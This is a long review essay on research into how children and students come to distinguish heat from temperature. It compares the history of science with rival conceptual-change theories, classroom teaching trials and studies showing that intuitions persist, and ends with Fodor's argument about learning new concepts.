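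The children thus first lacked a concept, then had one concept for two things, and then had a separate concept for each. The U-shaped results on mixing would fit a similar course for heat, in which very young children know hot and cold but not amounts of heat, and somewhat older children do not distinguish the two. But nobody has shown this for heat as thoroughly as the study of weight showed it for weight. Carey's detailed studies of children in the 1980s were about matter and living things. *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* (Carey, 2011) uses number as its example from childhood, and heat and temperature as its example from the history of science.

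### Children and the Florentines

Wiser (2012) uses the history of science to understand students' mistakes. She concluded from her studies that students often treat heat and temperature as one concept, as she and Carey thought the members of the Accademia del Cimento had done.

Some children's ideas about cold are close to those of the academicians. The academicians asked whether ice sends out cold that a mirror can focus, and some children speak of cold heat or think that metal attracts cold. In both cases cold acts in its own right and is more than a lack of heat, though some academicians suspected that cold is only the absence of heat.

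In Wiser and Carey's source-recipient account, the academicians also explained heating mainly by its source. The youngest children in the cross-cultural study did the same, naming the source and saying little about what happened between it and the object.

Amount and intensity also conflict in the thinking of both the academicians and the children. By the academicians' method with molten tin, a larger piece would have counted as hotter than a small one. Some of Erickson's children, as well as the children in New Zealand, more openly drew a similar conclusion, saying that size affects temperature, or that heat is the same as temperature and grows with volume. This difference may matter, because the academicians never stated the conclusion their method implied and might have rejected it if someone had pointed it out.

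The academicians and children differ most in how they used thermometers. An academician knew that two Florentine thermometers could give different numbers for the same day, so he is unlikely to have added two readings to find the temperature of a mixture. Children use thermometers already marked in degrees and don't need to think about what the numbers count, which seems to be part of the reason they add the two temperatures.

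Thermometer readings that contradicted expectations troubled both the schoolchildren and the academicians. Glessmer (2015) summarizes an article about schoolchildren who were sure that hats and sweaters are hot inside, since adults had told them every winter to put on warm clothes. They were confused when they could not get a thermometer to show it. Eventually most of them accepted that some things produce heat and others only keep it from escaping. The academicians distrusted some inconvenient readings, but they could give a specific physical reason, such as poor contact between the ice and the glass.

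The academicians also designed experiments to test their explanations, such as those with the floating glass beads and the covered mirror. Boschiero, in *Natural philosophical contention inside the Accademia del Cimento*, argues from their unpublished letters and manuscripts that they built only experiments they could interpret as support for their own natural philosophy. Even if he is right, they were theorizing deliberately.

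Smith and colleagues say that children are not aware of building and judging theories, but still think that children's ideas are coherent in the way a theory is. Carey and Spelke (1996) add that not all of a child's knowledge comes from theories, so anyone who compares children with scientists should specify which parts do.

### Does each child repeat the history?

Annenberg Learner, an American provider of teaching materials, tells teachers that many children share the eighteenth-century view of heat as a fluid, called caloric. Erickson's caloric viewpoint suggests the same thing. This similarity doesn't show that each child goes through the stages that natural philosophers went through.

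There is some evidence that children's learning repeats the history of science. Both children and natural philosophers seem to have thought about hot and cold sources before they thought about heat passing from one body to another. Some schoolchildren also seem to have a single concept for what Joseph Black separated into heat and temperature. Change was slow in both cases, and many secondary students still hold ideas common among younger children.

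But comparing children with the fluid theorists places them at a different historical stage from comparing them with the Florentines. Black, who separated quantity of heat from temperature, leaned towards the fluid theory. A child who thinks that heat is a substance may therefore distinguish it from temperature, and that belief could make the distinction easier, because people readily understand that a large vessel holds more fluid than a small one filled to the same level. So a survey that records only whether students think of heat as a substance is little evidence of whether they distinguish it from temperature.

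Some students also combine ideas from different centuries. Bill said that heat gives particles the energy to spread out when a solid melts, which sounds like nineteenth-century physics, and that temperature measures heat, which the academicians could have accepted. Children learn from teachers who live after Joule, and they pick up phrases such as "heat is a form of energy" before they know what the phrases rule out. The U-shaped path in the mixing tasks also has no obvious counterpart in the history. Children at first know that two equally cold cups make equally cold water, then get it wrong, then get it right again, and nobody has suggested that natural philosophers did the same.

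Language and culture may also influence children's first ideas about heat. Hewson and Hamlyn (1984) interviewed 20 Northern Sotho and Tswana people in southern Africa and considered language and culture as sources of the idea that heat is a fluid. If that idea comes largely from how people around a child talk, not every child has to pass through it, and children who grow up with another language might start with a different idea.

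## Rival accounts of what learners lack, 1983 to now

Researchers mostly agree about what students say about heat but disagree about why. Two of the main positions go back to one book, *Mental Models* (1983), which contained both Wiser and Carey's paper on the Florentine academicians and an early paper by Andrea diSessa, an education researcher at Berkeley. Wiser and Carey thought that people who confuse heat with temperature have a coherent but mistaken theory. DiSessa thought that everyday ideas about physics are too many and too loosely connected to make up a theory. In the early 1990s the psychologist Michelene Chi proposed that students put heat in the wrong basic category, treating it as a substance rather than a process.

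### A coherent theory

According to Wiser and Carey, many students use one concept for heat and temperature and hold the source-recipient picture, in which hot and cold things act on passive recipients. These ideas form a theory whose parts support one another, so a student cannot replace one part and keep the rest.

diSessa (2017), in *Conceptual Change in a Microcosm*, quotes a 1995 chapter in which Wiser explains how such students see thermal equilibration, the process by which a warm and a cold liquid come to one temperature. A physicist says that two bodies exchange heat until their temperatures are equal. Students with a single concept cannot state this principle, because it treats heat and temperature as different things. Nor do they feel the need for it, since they think it is simply in the nature of a hot thing to warm what it touches. Wiser allows that some students know that an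 object left in contact with a source ends up at the source's temperature, but she says that this belief is not central to their theory.

The psychologist Stella Vosniadou holds a variant called the framework theory, in which one broad set of assumptions gives rise to several more specific models. According to diSessa's *The Construction of Causal Schemes* (2014), Vosniadou and William Brewer's 1992 study of children's ideas about the shape of the earth assigned each child one such model. Two children with the same framework could therefore give different answers, but each child's answers should be consistent.

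### The wrong category

Chi and Hausmann (2003) give entities, processes and mental states as examples of the most basic categories, and suggest that scientific discoveries often require moving a problem from one category to another. In her early work, Chi argued that students mistakenly treat heat as an entity, a substance that a cup can hold or a blanket can trap.

Chi's later work puts more weight on the difference between two kinds of process, set out in *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes* (2005). The circulation of blood is a direct process, because the heart pumps and the blood moves as a result. The spread of dye through water is an emergent process, in which many molecules move at random and no part of the dye drives the rest. Chi counts the flow of heat as emergent too. Where hot water meets cold, a single collision between molecules can pass energy in either direction,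 but over many collisions the cold water gains energy. In her account, students who have no category for such processes will fit heat into one they do have, and further facts about heat will not correct the mistake.

Luce and Callanan describe a 1995 study in which Slotta, Chi and a colleague compared ninth graders with physics graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. One problem was about the temperatures of hot coffee after 20 minutes in a sealed Styrofoam cup and a sealed ceramic mug. The ninth graders more often spoke of heat as something that gets trapped or moves from object to object, while the physicists more often spoke of a process of energy transfer.

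These word choices are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Luce and Callanan point out, a standard physics textbook also says that a system absorbs heat or gives it off. Gupta, Hammer and Redish (2010) went further, arguing that experts and novices both move between categories, often usefully. By then, Slotta and Chi had accepted that a person can keep both the substance and process categories and learn when to use each. This is a large concession, because it means a student who talks about heat as a substance may not be making a mistake.

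The category account has some experimental support. Slotta and Chi taught one group of undergraduates about emergent processes in general, while a control group did an unrelated computer task. Both groups then studied a text on electricity. In a piece published by SERC (2010), a centre for science education, Slotta recalls that the trained group talked about electric current differently and chose different answers to the physics problems. The experiment suggests that teaching a category can help with a topic that belongs to it, though it did not test learning about heat.

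Wiser and Carey would say that Black had overcome the students' difficulty, but by Chi's standard he still put heat in the wrong category, because he leaned towards the theory that heat is a fluid.

### Many small intuitions

diSessa thinks people's everyday physics consists of hundreds or more small intuitions, which he calls phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. Each is a sense of what naturally happens in a certain kind of situation. One is that more effort gets more result, and people apply it to throwing a ball and to studying for an exam. Another is that things move in the direction you push them. P-prims have no standard names, and people are not usually aware of using them. He calls this view "knowledge in pieces".

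In his view, a p-prim is neither true nor false in itself. The idea that things move the way you push them works for a chair at rest but gives the wrong answer for a ball that is already rolling, because the push combines with the ball's existing motion. A student's mistake may therefore come from applying a sound intuition to the wrong situation, and learning may consist partly of finding out which situations it fits.

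The accounts lead to different expectations:

| Account | One student's answers across tasks | What can change first | Value of existing ideas for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent theory | Follow from one set of linked concepts | Little, because the concepts change together | Low, since they belong to the wrong theory |
| Framework theory | Follow from one specific model, which may differ between students | The specific model, more easily than the framework | Limited by the framework |
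| Wrong category | Treat heat as a substance or a direct process | The student's stock of categories | Low, since they belong to the wrong category |
| Knowledge in pieces | Vary with the situation | Any single intuition, or the situations in which the student uses it | High, if the student applies them in the right place |

### How one class explained cooling

In 2004, 2005 and 2006, diSessa's group taught thermal equilibration to three classes of early high-school age. Two were summer enrichment classes and one was at a private school. The aim was for students to understand Newton's law of cooling, which says that a body's temperature changes at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and that of its surroundings:

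dT/dt = k(Tₐ − T)

Here T is the temperature of the body, Tₐ that of its surroundings, and k a constant for the particular body and setting. If k is 0.1 per minute, a test tube of water at 80 °C in a large bath that stays at 20 °C cools at first by 6 °C a minute. At 50 °C it cools by 3 °C a minute, and at 26 °C by only 0.6 °C a minute. A graph of its temperature is steep at first and then flattens out.

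diSessa searched the video recordings for explanations that students had worked out for themselves before the teacher introduced the law. He counted only explanations that the students could defend, used in several situations and shared with most of the class. He found two, one of them nearly correct.

The nearly correct one came from the private school, in a class of six. On the first day the students discussed a glass of cold milk left on a table, drew graphs of how it would warm, and measured the temperature of test tubes of hot and cold water in baths. At the start of the second day, the teacher asked why the temperature changed fast at first and then slowly. A few minutes into the discussion, a student whom diSessa calls W said that liquids like to be in equilibrium. "So, when one is way off, they sort of freak out," he said, and work harder to get there. He said that nearer to equilibrium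 they are calmer and drift towards it slowly.

The other students laughed, but they adopted the explanation. Minutes later, W used it to explain that the hot water's curve began more steeply than the cold water's because the hot water started further from room temperature. Two days later, another student gave the same reason without mentioning freaking out. The students had dropped the idea that water has feelings and kept the relation between temperature difference and rate of temperature change, which is Newton's law of cooling.

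In diSessa's analysis, W began with the intuition that something out of balance settles back by itself, slowing as it goes. People who apply this intuition, for example to a pair of scales, do not usually look for a cause. When W described the water as freaking out, he was treating it as something that makes an effort, so he could use the intuition that more effort gives more result. He connected the effort to the difference in temperature and the result to the speed of change, and both connections happen to be correct. His classmate R had said the day before that the hot water was "shocked", but she thought the cold bath was acting on it, and she did not reach the law by herself.

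The other explanation came from a summer class that had drawn graphs but not yet measured anything. Its students agreed that milk warms slowly at first, then steadily, then slowly again as it nears room temperature. In fact, warming is fastest at the start. One student, D, drew a straight line, then said almost at once that the warming would start slowly. Another thought the temperature would double every minute, from 2 °C to 4 °C to 8 °C, and stop rising abruptly at 22 °C.

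### What diSessa concludes

diSessa argues that W's class contradicts the theory account in several ways. If students had only the source-recipient picture for thinking about heat, they should have used it. But in the two classes whose explanations he analysed closely, he found clear evidence of its central belief in only one student, who was not in W's class. W thought that both liquids freak out, so neither was a passive recipient. He also drew on intuitions that diSessa had originally identified in interviews about force and motion, which suggests that students do not keep their ideas about heat separate from their ideas about mechanics. And a belief that Wiser considered marginal, that temperatures become equal, became the centre of the class's explanation within an hour or two.

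He objects more pointedly to Chi, who thought students fail to understand thermal equilibration because they look for an agent that directly causes the change. W's class succeeded because he introduced such an agent, and the students then gave it up without being told to. If the idea of an agent blocked understanding, this should not have happened.

diSessa notes that a single case can refute a claim that something never happens, but cannot show how often it does. In his experience of at least six other classes, W's route was rare. He is also the main proponent of knowledge in pieces, and his group designed the lessons, though he has offered the videos to researchers who want to check his analysis. The list of p-prims is large, so an analyst who looks for them will probably find some that fit. This is less of a concern here because he had described the main ones in 1993, years before W spoke.

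### Replies open to the other accounts

A defender of the theory account could answer that W's class never had to distinguish heat from temperature. Newton's law of cooling mentions only temperatures, and diSessa says the students did not use the concept of heat. Newton published the law in 1701, about sixty years before Black's work on heat, and wrote of degrees of heat. If McKie and Heathcote were right that nobody before Black distinguished the two quantities, Newton found the law with one concept, and W's class could have done the same.

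The distinction would matter in a slightly different experiment. Suppose 100 g of water at 80 °C exchanges heat with 300 g of water at 20 °C, and no heat escapes. Both end at 35 °C, so the small amount cools by 45 degrees while the large amount warms by only 15. The temperature difference between them is the same for both at every moment, so it cannot explain why one changes three times as fast as the other. The rates differ because both exchange the same quantity of heat, 4,500 calories, and the larger mass needs more heat for each degree. Some sixth graders in another of diSessa's classes did notice that a room would change more than an object larger than the room. Their remark is closer to a test for two concepts than anything W said.

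W's and R's first-day descriptions are also closer to the source-recipient picture than diSessa allows. W described the milk and the room as battling, with the stronger affecting the weaker more, and R described the cold bath as acting on the hot water. The academicians also ranked sources by strength and treated cold as something that acts. But in W's battle both sides affect each other, so neither is a purely passive recipient.

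Chi could reply that nobody in W's class moved heat into a new category, so the class did not do the kind of learning she considers hard. diSessa accepts that his case gives no grounds for rejecting this reply. He adds that the students did seem to change the kind of explanation they gave, from a balance that restores itself, to an agent, to a mathematical rule. If that change was also hard, Chi's account leaves an important difficulty unexplained. diSessa's group had found the change hard to teach, but he had no direct measure of how hard it was.

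Some of his other evidence fits Chi's account better. Many students in the three classes knew that heat has to do with moving molecules, but none of the classes built a successful explanation on that knowledge. One student reasoned that cooling must be faster than warming because moving things are easier to slow down than to speed up. The student was treating the whole liquid as if it behaved like one molecule, which is the mistake we would expect from someone who had no idea of an emergent process.

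### Are a student's answers consistent?

The accounts disagree most directly about whether one student's answers fit together across tasks. On Wiser and Carey's account, students have a single concept for heat and temperature, which leads to contradictions in a predictable pattern, so contradictions alone do not refute it. If a student thinks a large block of ice is colder than a small one because there is more of it, she should also expect a large pan of boiling water to be hotter than a small one. On diSessa's account, her answer about the ice predicts her answer about the pan much less well, because a different situation may trigger a different intuition.

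The most direct measurements are of children's ideas about force, not heat, and are summarized here from diSessa, who took part in the dispute. In 2002 Ioannides and Vosniadou reported that children's ideas about force were highly consistent. In 2004 diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly nearly repeated the study and got very different results. The two teams sorted answers with different schemes, so the disagreement could have come from the schemes rather than the children. In 2011 Clark, D'Angelo and Schleigh applied both schemes to students in the Philippines, Turkey, China, Mexico and the United States. According to diSessa, their results agreed with his team's throughout and not with those of Ioannides and Vosniadou.

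This is fairly strong evidence against consistent theories of force, because the result held in five countries and under the other side's scheme. It is weaker evidence about heat, since a person might have scattered ideas about one subject and a coherent theory of another. In 1997 Samarapungavan and Wiers found substantial consistency in children's ideas about the origin of species. Smith, Carey and Wiser found that children of about 5 to 7 used "heavy" for both weight and density, which is also evidence that a confusion can be systematic.

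On heat, Clark's 2006 interviews with eighth graders favour diSessa's account. The source-recipient picture does not obviously explain why one student expected wood and metal to be equally hot in a car trunk but not in an oven. diSessa adds that over a longer period Clark's students gradually used more correct ideas and fewer wrong ones, and increasingly combined the correct ones. Slow progress does not rule out the theory account, since no one in the dispute claims that a theory changes suddenly, but the pattern is easier to explain if students are rearranging many separate ideas.

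Wiser explained inconsistent answers differently. She warned in 1995 that researchers may ask about situations to which students do not think their theory applies, and then mistake the inconsistency for a lack of theory. This is reasonable, since a theory should be judged only on the questions it is meant to cover. But researchers have to say beforehand which questions those are. Otherwise they can dismiss any inconsistent answer as outside the theory's scope.

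Others see inconsistency as a sign that a child is moving from one theory to another. Luce and Callanan describe a 2003 study by Mazens and Lautrey, who interviewed children aged 6 to 10 about sound and found that the same child could treat it as a substance in some respects and as a process in others. Mazens and Lautrey took this as evidence that children change theories gradually. Luce and Callanan point out that the finding fits knowledge in pieces just as well. They conclude that the three accounts are difficult to tell apart by experiment, because supporters of each can explain much the same data.

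Researchers can test the transition explanation by following the same children for long enough. A child who is moving between two theories should be consistent before and after the change. If she is inconsistent from the beginning, she probably had no earlier theory.

Priyadarshini, Dasgupta and Murthy argued in 2023 that students have unconscious models as well as ones they can state. But most studies of consistency classify what students say. A student could give contradictory explanations while a single unconscious model guides her predictions, or recite one textbook explanation while her predictions vary. A good test would therefore compare predictions as well as explanations.

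Luce and Callanan also note that some recent researchers study how learners combine bodily experience, metaphor, and everyday and scientific language, instead of choosing between the accounts. Teachers still have to choose, because the accounts lead to conflicting advice, though the combined approach may be sensible for describing learners. Wiser wanted lessons to present the physicist's theory as a self-contained network, so that students would not borrow from their own theory. Slotta and Chi warned teachers in 2006 not to try to "bridge the gap" between students' misconceptions and physics. diSessa recommends searching widely for intuitions to build on, including intuitions from other subjects. W's class shows that building on intuitions can work for the law of cooling, so Slotta and Chi's general warning is too strong. The course did not include a lesson on the difference between heat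 and temperature, so we don't know from it whether the method works there too.

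## Teaching the distinction in classrooms, 1980s to now

The quickest way to teach the difference between heat and temperature is to write the two definitions on the board. Many students will remember them well enough to repeat them in a test.

A student whose only concept is hotness can still make sense of both definitions. She knows that a thermometer measures hotness and that it spreads from a stove to a pan, so she can take "temperature" to mean the hotness in the pan and "heat" to mean hotness on its way there. Carey made the same point about younger children, who attach a new word to a concept they already have. If the teacher asks whether a cup of scalding water or a warm bath would give off more heat, this student may still choose the cup.

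Calculations don't reveal the problem either, because a student can multiply the mass, the specific heat and the change in temperature to get Q without knowing what Q is.

*Effect of Conceptual Change Oriented Instruction on Students' Understanding of Heat* (Baser, 2006) gives some idea of how much ordinary lessons achieve. A class of 36 seventh graders in Turkey, aged 12 or 13, studied heat and temperature for about four weeks. Their teacher lectured, wrote definitions on the board and solved numerical problems, and the students did experiments and wrote reports. Their average score on a 25-question test of common misconceptions rose from 13.5 to 16.05, so on average they still got more than a third of the questions wrong.

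### Wiser's computer models

Since the 1980s, Marianne Wiser has tried to teach students the distinction with computer models that show heat and temperature as two visible features of one picture. Heat is a total amount, and temperature is how densely that amount is packed. Wiser (2012), in *Use of History of Science to Understand and Remedy Students' Misconceptions*, presents these models as a remedy for mistakes that the history helps to explain.

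A simplified picture of this kind can represent the cup and the bath compared at the beginning. Each box stands for 0.25 kg of water, and each dot stands for the heat that warms one box by 1 °C. A box at 0 °C has no dots.

| Body | Boxes | Dots | Dots per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup at 90 °C | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Bath at 40 °C | 600 | 24,000 | 40 |
| Cup poured into bath | 601 | 24,090 | about 40.08 |

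The bath has far more dots, but the cup's dots are more crowded, so a student can see why both "the cup is hotter" and "the bath has more heat" are true. The last line gives the final temperature without a formula. The picture also helps students who mistakenly add temperatures. Pouring together two equal cups at 10 °C doubles the dots from 10 to 20, but it also doubles the boxes, so each box still has 10 dots.

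The picture becomes harder to use with more than one substance. Mercury needs only about one-thirtieth as much heat per degree as the same weight of water, so for equal crowding to mean equal temperature, a box of mercury would have to stand for about thirty times the weight of a box of water. Melting is even harder to show, because ice at its melting point takes in many dots without getting hotter. The designer then has to draw some dots differently, much as Black distinguished this heat by calling it latent.

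Drawing heat as dots also makes it look like a substance, which Chi would object to. This seems an acceptable drawback for beginners if the picture helps them tell heat from temperature, since Black made that distinction while holding a similar view of heat.

In the late 1980s Wiser and a colleague, Kipman, compared classes that used the models with classes that didn't. The National Science Foundation then funded a longer series of studies from 1990 to 1995 with about $628,000. Two of these were classroom studies of ninth graders, in which one group was to learn from several interactive models and the other from a more standard course. Students in the standard course were to use experiments to find the laws of thermal physics and then apply them to problems. This made the comparison fairly demanding, because the second group was to get much more than definitions.

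Wiser thought that students separate the two concepts in a definite series of stages, and that lessons should follow the same order. To study the stages, she planned to track individual students for a month as they worked with a computer model. She also wanted to find out whether teaching students about the nature of scientific knowledge helps. The foundation's record of the grant describes these plans but no results, so it does not show how much the models added to experiments and laws.

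Researchers had a similar experience with weight and density, which children also fail to distinguish. Density is to weight roughly as temperature is to quantity of heat, since density is the amount of matter in a given volume. *Using Conceptual Models to Facilitate Conceptual Change* (1992) describes a curriculum built on models of this kind. It reports that using them to change children's concepts turned out to be complicated, and it proposes revisions that might make the lessons work for more children.

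### Is heat hot?

A student may accept a computer picture that shows heat as dots and still not connect it with anything outside the lesson. She may decide that scientists use "heat" for the dots, while real heat is what comes off a radiator. She has then learned a second meaning for the word without changing her everyday idea.

Wiser and Amin (2001), in *Is heat hot?*, tried to prevent this. The question in their title separates the two meanings of heat, which is hot in everyday speech but neither hot nor cold in physics. Bodies have temperatures, but the energy that passes between them does not. Heat can even pass from ice at −5 °C to ice at −20 °C.

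Wiser and Amin explicitly taught their students that scientists may use a familiar word for something different, and that the scientific view can explain the everyday one. For example, a radiator feels hot because energy passes from it and warms the skin, which is why people talk about heat as if it were hot. Wiser and Amin report that this helped students stop thinking of heat as something hot.

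Teachers can also present the two meanings as equally valid, one for the kitchen and one for the laboratory. Wiser and Amin think this is hard for young adolescents, who struggle to see how two different views can both be right. Their own method avoids this difficulty by giving students a reason to prefer the physicist's view, which explains the everyday view but can't be explained by it.

These lessons bring in the students' own ideas, which Wiser wanted to keep out in 1995. But the lessons treat those ideas as something to explain, while diSessa would build on them.

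The wider research aimed to follow closely how students' ideas of heat changed as they learned. This works well for seeing how a student's idea changes, but it is a poor way to find out how many students in an ordinary class would change theirs. For that, researchers would need to present the everyday and scientific views as related in some classes and as alternatives in others, then test both groups some months later.

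### Temperature probes and heat flow

The education researchers Marcia Linn and Nancy Songer worked with whole classes over several years. Their students connected temperature probes to a computer, which graphed the readings during the experiment. A student could watch the curve for a hot drink flatten as the drink approached room temperature, instead of reading a thermometer every minute and plotting the points afterwards.

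Linn and Songer taught a 13-week course on thermodynamics to four successive cohorts of eighth graders, with 100 to 200 students in each. They changed the lessons each time but kept the same basic experiments and software. Understanding at the end of the course was two to four times as high when students also predicted the result of each experiment, reconciled the prediction with what happened, and used a single account of heat flow to connect the results of different experiments.

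Every cohort had the probes, so they can't have caused the improvement, a useful result for schools thinking of buying equipment. But the cohorts were different students in successive courses, and whoever taught the later versions may have become better at it. Even after a fourfold increase, most of a class may still not understand the material if very few students did at the start.

The heat-flow account covers where heat goes and how fast, but not what heat is. The usual alternative in schools is to relate heat to the motion of molecules. In *Creating lifelong science learners*, Linn and Muilenburg (1996) compared the two over a longer period, with one group of eighth graders learning the heat-flow account and another the molecular one. The heat-flow group learned more of the subject and solved problems more effectively.

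Linn and Muilenburg's explanation is that students can easily demonstrate heat flow in the laboratory, whereas the molecular account is closer to the truth but counterintuitive and hard to test in school. This is plausible, since a student can use two probes to check whether a metal spoon carries heat away from soup faster than a wooden one, but the probes cannot test whether this happens because the molecules in the metal pass on their energy faster.

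The comparison suggests that thinking of heat as something that flows does little harm at age 13, at least for problems about warming and cooling. It does not show whether this idea does harm later, when students have to learn that stirring can warm water even though no heat flows into it.

LearnLab's *Learning About Emergence and Heat Transfer* proposes testing whether the training in emergent processes that Slotta and Chi had tried with electricity would help students understand heat. Students in a college chemistry course would learn the difference between direct and emergent processes in a lesson on diffusion, and the researchers would see whether they then understood heat transfer better than students who had not had that lesson.

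Some designers have tried to make the molecular account easier to test. Concord Consortium's *Land of Bump* describes a "thermoscope", a pair of temperature probes that control moving particles on a screen. The hotter the probe, the faster the particles move. Children used it in three classroom lessons, along with an infrared camera and an online story about particles. The display gives temperature a meaning beyond a number. But the particles would move at the same speed for a cup of water and a bath at the same temperature, so a child would see nothing that corresponds to the bath's greater quantity of heat.

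Ron Thornton and David Sokoloff's lab guide on heat and temperature, described on the physics teaching site PhysPort, uses two temperature probes and, in about half of the investigations, a "heat pulser", a heater that delivers heat in equal bursts. Students count bursts to find the quantity of heat and read a probe to find the temperature. If each burst supplies 1,000 joules, one burst warms 100 g of water by about 2.4 °C and 200 g by about 1.2 °C. Students can also keep adding bursts to melting ice and see that the temperature stays the same. This lets them work through Black's argument in minutes, and it seems to me the most direct of these methods because each quantity has its own instrument.

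### Provoking a conflict

Many science educators in this period followed a 1982 method by George Posner and colleagues for replacing a student's idea. The student must become dissatisfied with the old idea, understand the new one, find that it solves the problem at hand, and see that it will solve others. Baser tested this method on a second class of 38 students in the Turkish school. They had the same teacher, the same experiments and the same number of hours as the class that had ordinary lessons.

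In one experiment, students put their hands in bowls of water at different temperatures and found that the same water can feel hot to one hand and cool to the other. The ordinary class did the experiment and wrote it up. The other class began with a story about two children washing their hands under the same tap on a winter day. The child who has been indoors says the water is very cold, and the child who has just come in from outside says it is lukewarm. The students argued about who was right before doing the experiment.

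Next they touched the wooden and iron parts of their desks. Most said that the iron felt colder but might not be, and a thermometer showed that both parts were at the same temperature. The teacher explained that they had felt energy passing between the finger and the desk.

This class's average rose from 12.94 to 19.60 out of 25, while the ordinary class's rose from 13.50 to 16.05. (One table in the paper swaps the two final averages, but the text and abstract agree on which class did better.) The final difference is about 0.9 of a standard deviation, which is large for a change in how students do the same experiments.

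There are several reasons to expect a smaller effect elsewhere. Each method was used in only one class, so other differences between the classes could have contributed to the result. Baser wrote the test himself and based its wrong answers on the same list of misconceptions that the lessons were meant to correct. Students' scores on a test of logical thinking accounted for more than twice as much of the variation in results as the teaching method did. The desk lesson teaches that touch is a poor guide to temperature. The Florentine academicians knew this, and a student could learn it thoroughly and still have one concept for heat and temperature.

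Other trials that Baser reviews had similar results. In 2004 Clark and Jorde added a model of touch to a computer display of objects reaching the same temperature, so that students could see why some objects feel colder. These students did better than a control group both right after the lessons and on a delayed test. *Energy Transformations*, Let's Learn Together's summary of research on teaching about energy, reports more cautiously that lessons designed around students' difficulties seem to do better than traditional ones, but that the main difficulties remain.

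### How long it takes, and what the teacher has to know

The more successful courses all took a lot of time. Linn and Songer's took 13 weeks. Baser's students had about four hours a week for four weeks, and the four units of Thornton and Sokoloff's guide take about three hours each. Wiser planned a month for a single student with a computer model. A school that gives the topic two lessons can probably teach little more than the definitions.

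The teacher also needs to understand the distinction. A teacher who treats heat and temperature as one concept can read out the definitions and mark the calculations without ever noticing a problem. When a student says that the bigger block of ice is colder because it has more cold in it, such a teacher may correct the answer without seeing the confusion that produced it.

*The microcomputer and practical work in science laboratories* points out that most research on concepts of heat and temperature has been about children. It advises teachers to use the computer probes in their own training first, in a way that changes their own concepts, and says they will then recognize what the probes can do for students. At least two of the trials in Baser's review tested lessons for teachers. In one, from 2002, teachers whose lessons were designed to change their concepts of thermodynamics gained more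 than a control group did.

Teachers need to know both the physics and what students are likely to believe. Baser's story about the tap works because it starts from one of these likely beliefs, and someone who knew only the correct account would have no reason to tell it.

### What happens to the old idea

Several psychologists now doubt that students lose the old concept when they learn the distinction, although Carey's account of conceptual change could suggest that they do. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked 65 American undergraduates to judge 200 statements about science as true or false, as quickly as they could without making mistakes. Half of the statements had the same answer in a child's view of the world and in science, and the other half had opposite answers.

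| Statement about heat | Child's view | Science, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ovens produce heat | True | True |
| Rain produces heat | False | False |
| Coats produce heat | True | False |
| Pressure produces heat | False | True |

Shtulman and Valcarcel tested students on statements from ten subjects, including thermodynamics. The students judged 85 per cent of the thermodynamics statements correctly when the early theory and the scientific one agreed, and 61 per cent when they conflicted. They took an average of 3.59 seconds on the first kind and 4.15 seconds on the second. Only fractions showed a bigger delay. The researchers concluded that the early theory survives and competes with the scientific one.

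A score of 61 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so many of these students may never have learned the physics. They had taken an average of only 2.2 college courses in science and mathematics. Shtulman and Valcarcel partly answer this objection by counting only correct answers, and the delay for thermodynamics remains. But some correct answers must have been lucky guesses, and because people guess slowly, these may account for part of the delay.

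The statements about heat are also loosely worded. Pressure by itself does not produce heat. Compressing a gas warms it, but physicists attribute this to work. A student who knows this might hesitate over the statement that pressure produces heat, or call it false. Familiarity could also cause some of the delay, since most people have heard that ovens give out heat and few have considered whether coats do. These objections don't refute the result, because the students were less accurate on the conflicting statements in all ten subjects and significantly slower in eight.

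The full paper, *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012), extended the work to 150 students, according to Scientific American. Later researchers have looked for the same delay in people who certainly know the science. In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young (2024) report that scientists judge counterintuitive statements faster and more accurately than other people do, but still more slowly than they judge intuitive ones. They add that many of those scientists were answering questions outside their own fields. Brain imaging of people who answer such questions correctly shows more activity in areas associated with suppressing a response, which is indirect evidence that scientific knowledge and intuition compete.

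Shtulman and Young then tested whether teaching removes the delay. They gave 138 undergraduates a tutorial on life or matter that explained the science and refuted common misconceptions. Afterwards the students judged counterintuitive statements more accurately, but no faster. In a separate experiment with 100 students, showing scientific diagrams instead of everyday photographs between the statements had the same effect. Some of the statements about matter concerned temperature, but neither experiment tested whether students could tell temperature from quantity of heat.

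So teaching seems to help people choose the scientific answer without getting rid of the other one. *Explanatory Coexistence* suggests that this is because early concepts remain useful for some purposes. This is plausible for heat. Someone reaching for a pan needs to know whether it will burn her, and a rough idea of hotness is as useful for that as physics. She needs to distinguish heat from temperature when she wants to work out how long the pan will take to warm a litre of soup.

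## How anyone learns a concept they cannot yet express

A student with one concept for heat and temperature has to use that concept to understand her teacher's explanation of the difference. If the explanation makes sense only to someone who already has both concepts, it is not clear how it could help her. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning never gives anyone a concept they could not already express.

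### Fodor's argument

Fodor relied on a common account of how people learn concepts. In a typical experiment, a person looks at cards, some of which the experimenter calls "daxes", and tries to work out what a dax is. She may guess that daxes are red, see a red card that is not a dax, and then guess that they are red squares. If the new guess keeps working, she has learned what a dax is. But she could make that guess only because she already had the concepts of red and square, so the word "dax" gives her a shorter way to say something she could already say.

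Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, answers the philosopher Georges Rey, who had defended Fodor's conclusions against her. She gives Rey's version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. All learning consists of forming hypotheses and confirming them.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts she already has, or in logical combinations of them.
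3. Most concepts that have a simple word of their own, such as "dog", are not combinations of other concepts.
4. To learn such a concept, a person would therefore need a hypothesis that already contained it. So she cannot learn it, and if she has it, it must be innate.

If people learn only by testing hypotheses stated in concepts they already have, learning can never increase their expressive power, the range of thoughts their concepts allow. If simple words also lack definitions, almost every concept with its own simple word is innate. Carey calls this conclusion "Mad Dog Nativism" and puts the number of such words in the *Oxford English Dictionary* at over 500,000.

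Niyogi and Snedeker (2005) restate the argument and defend the claim that learning is hypothesis testing on the grounds that nobody has an alternative. Everyone who wrote about concept learning assumed that it was hypothesis testing, except the behaviourists, who explained learning without concepts.

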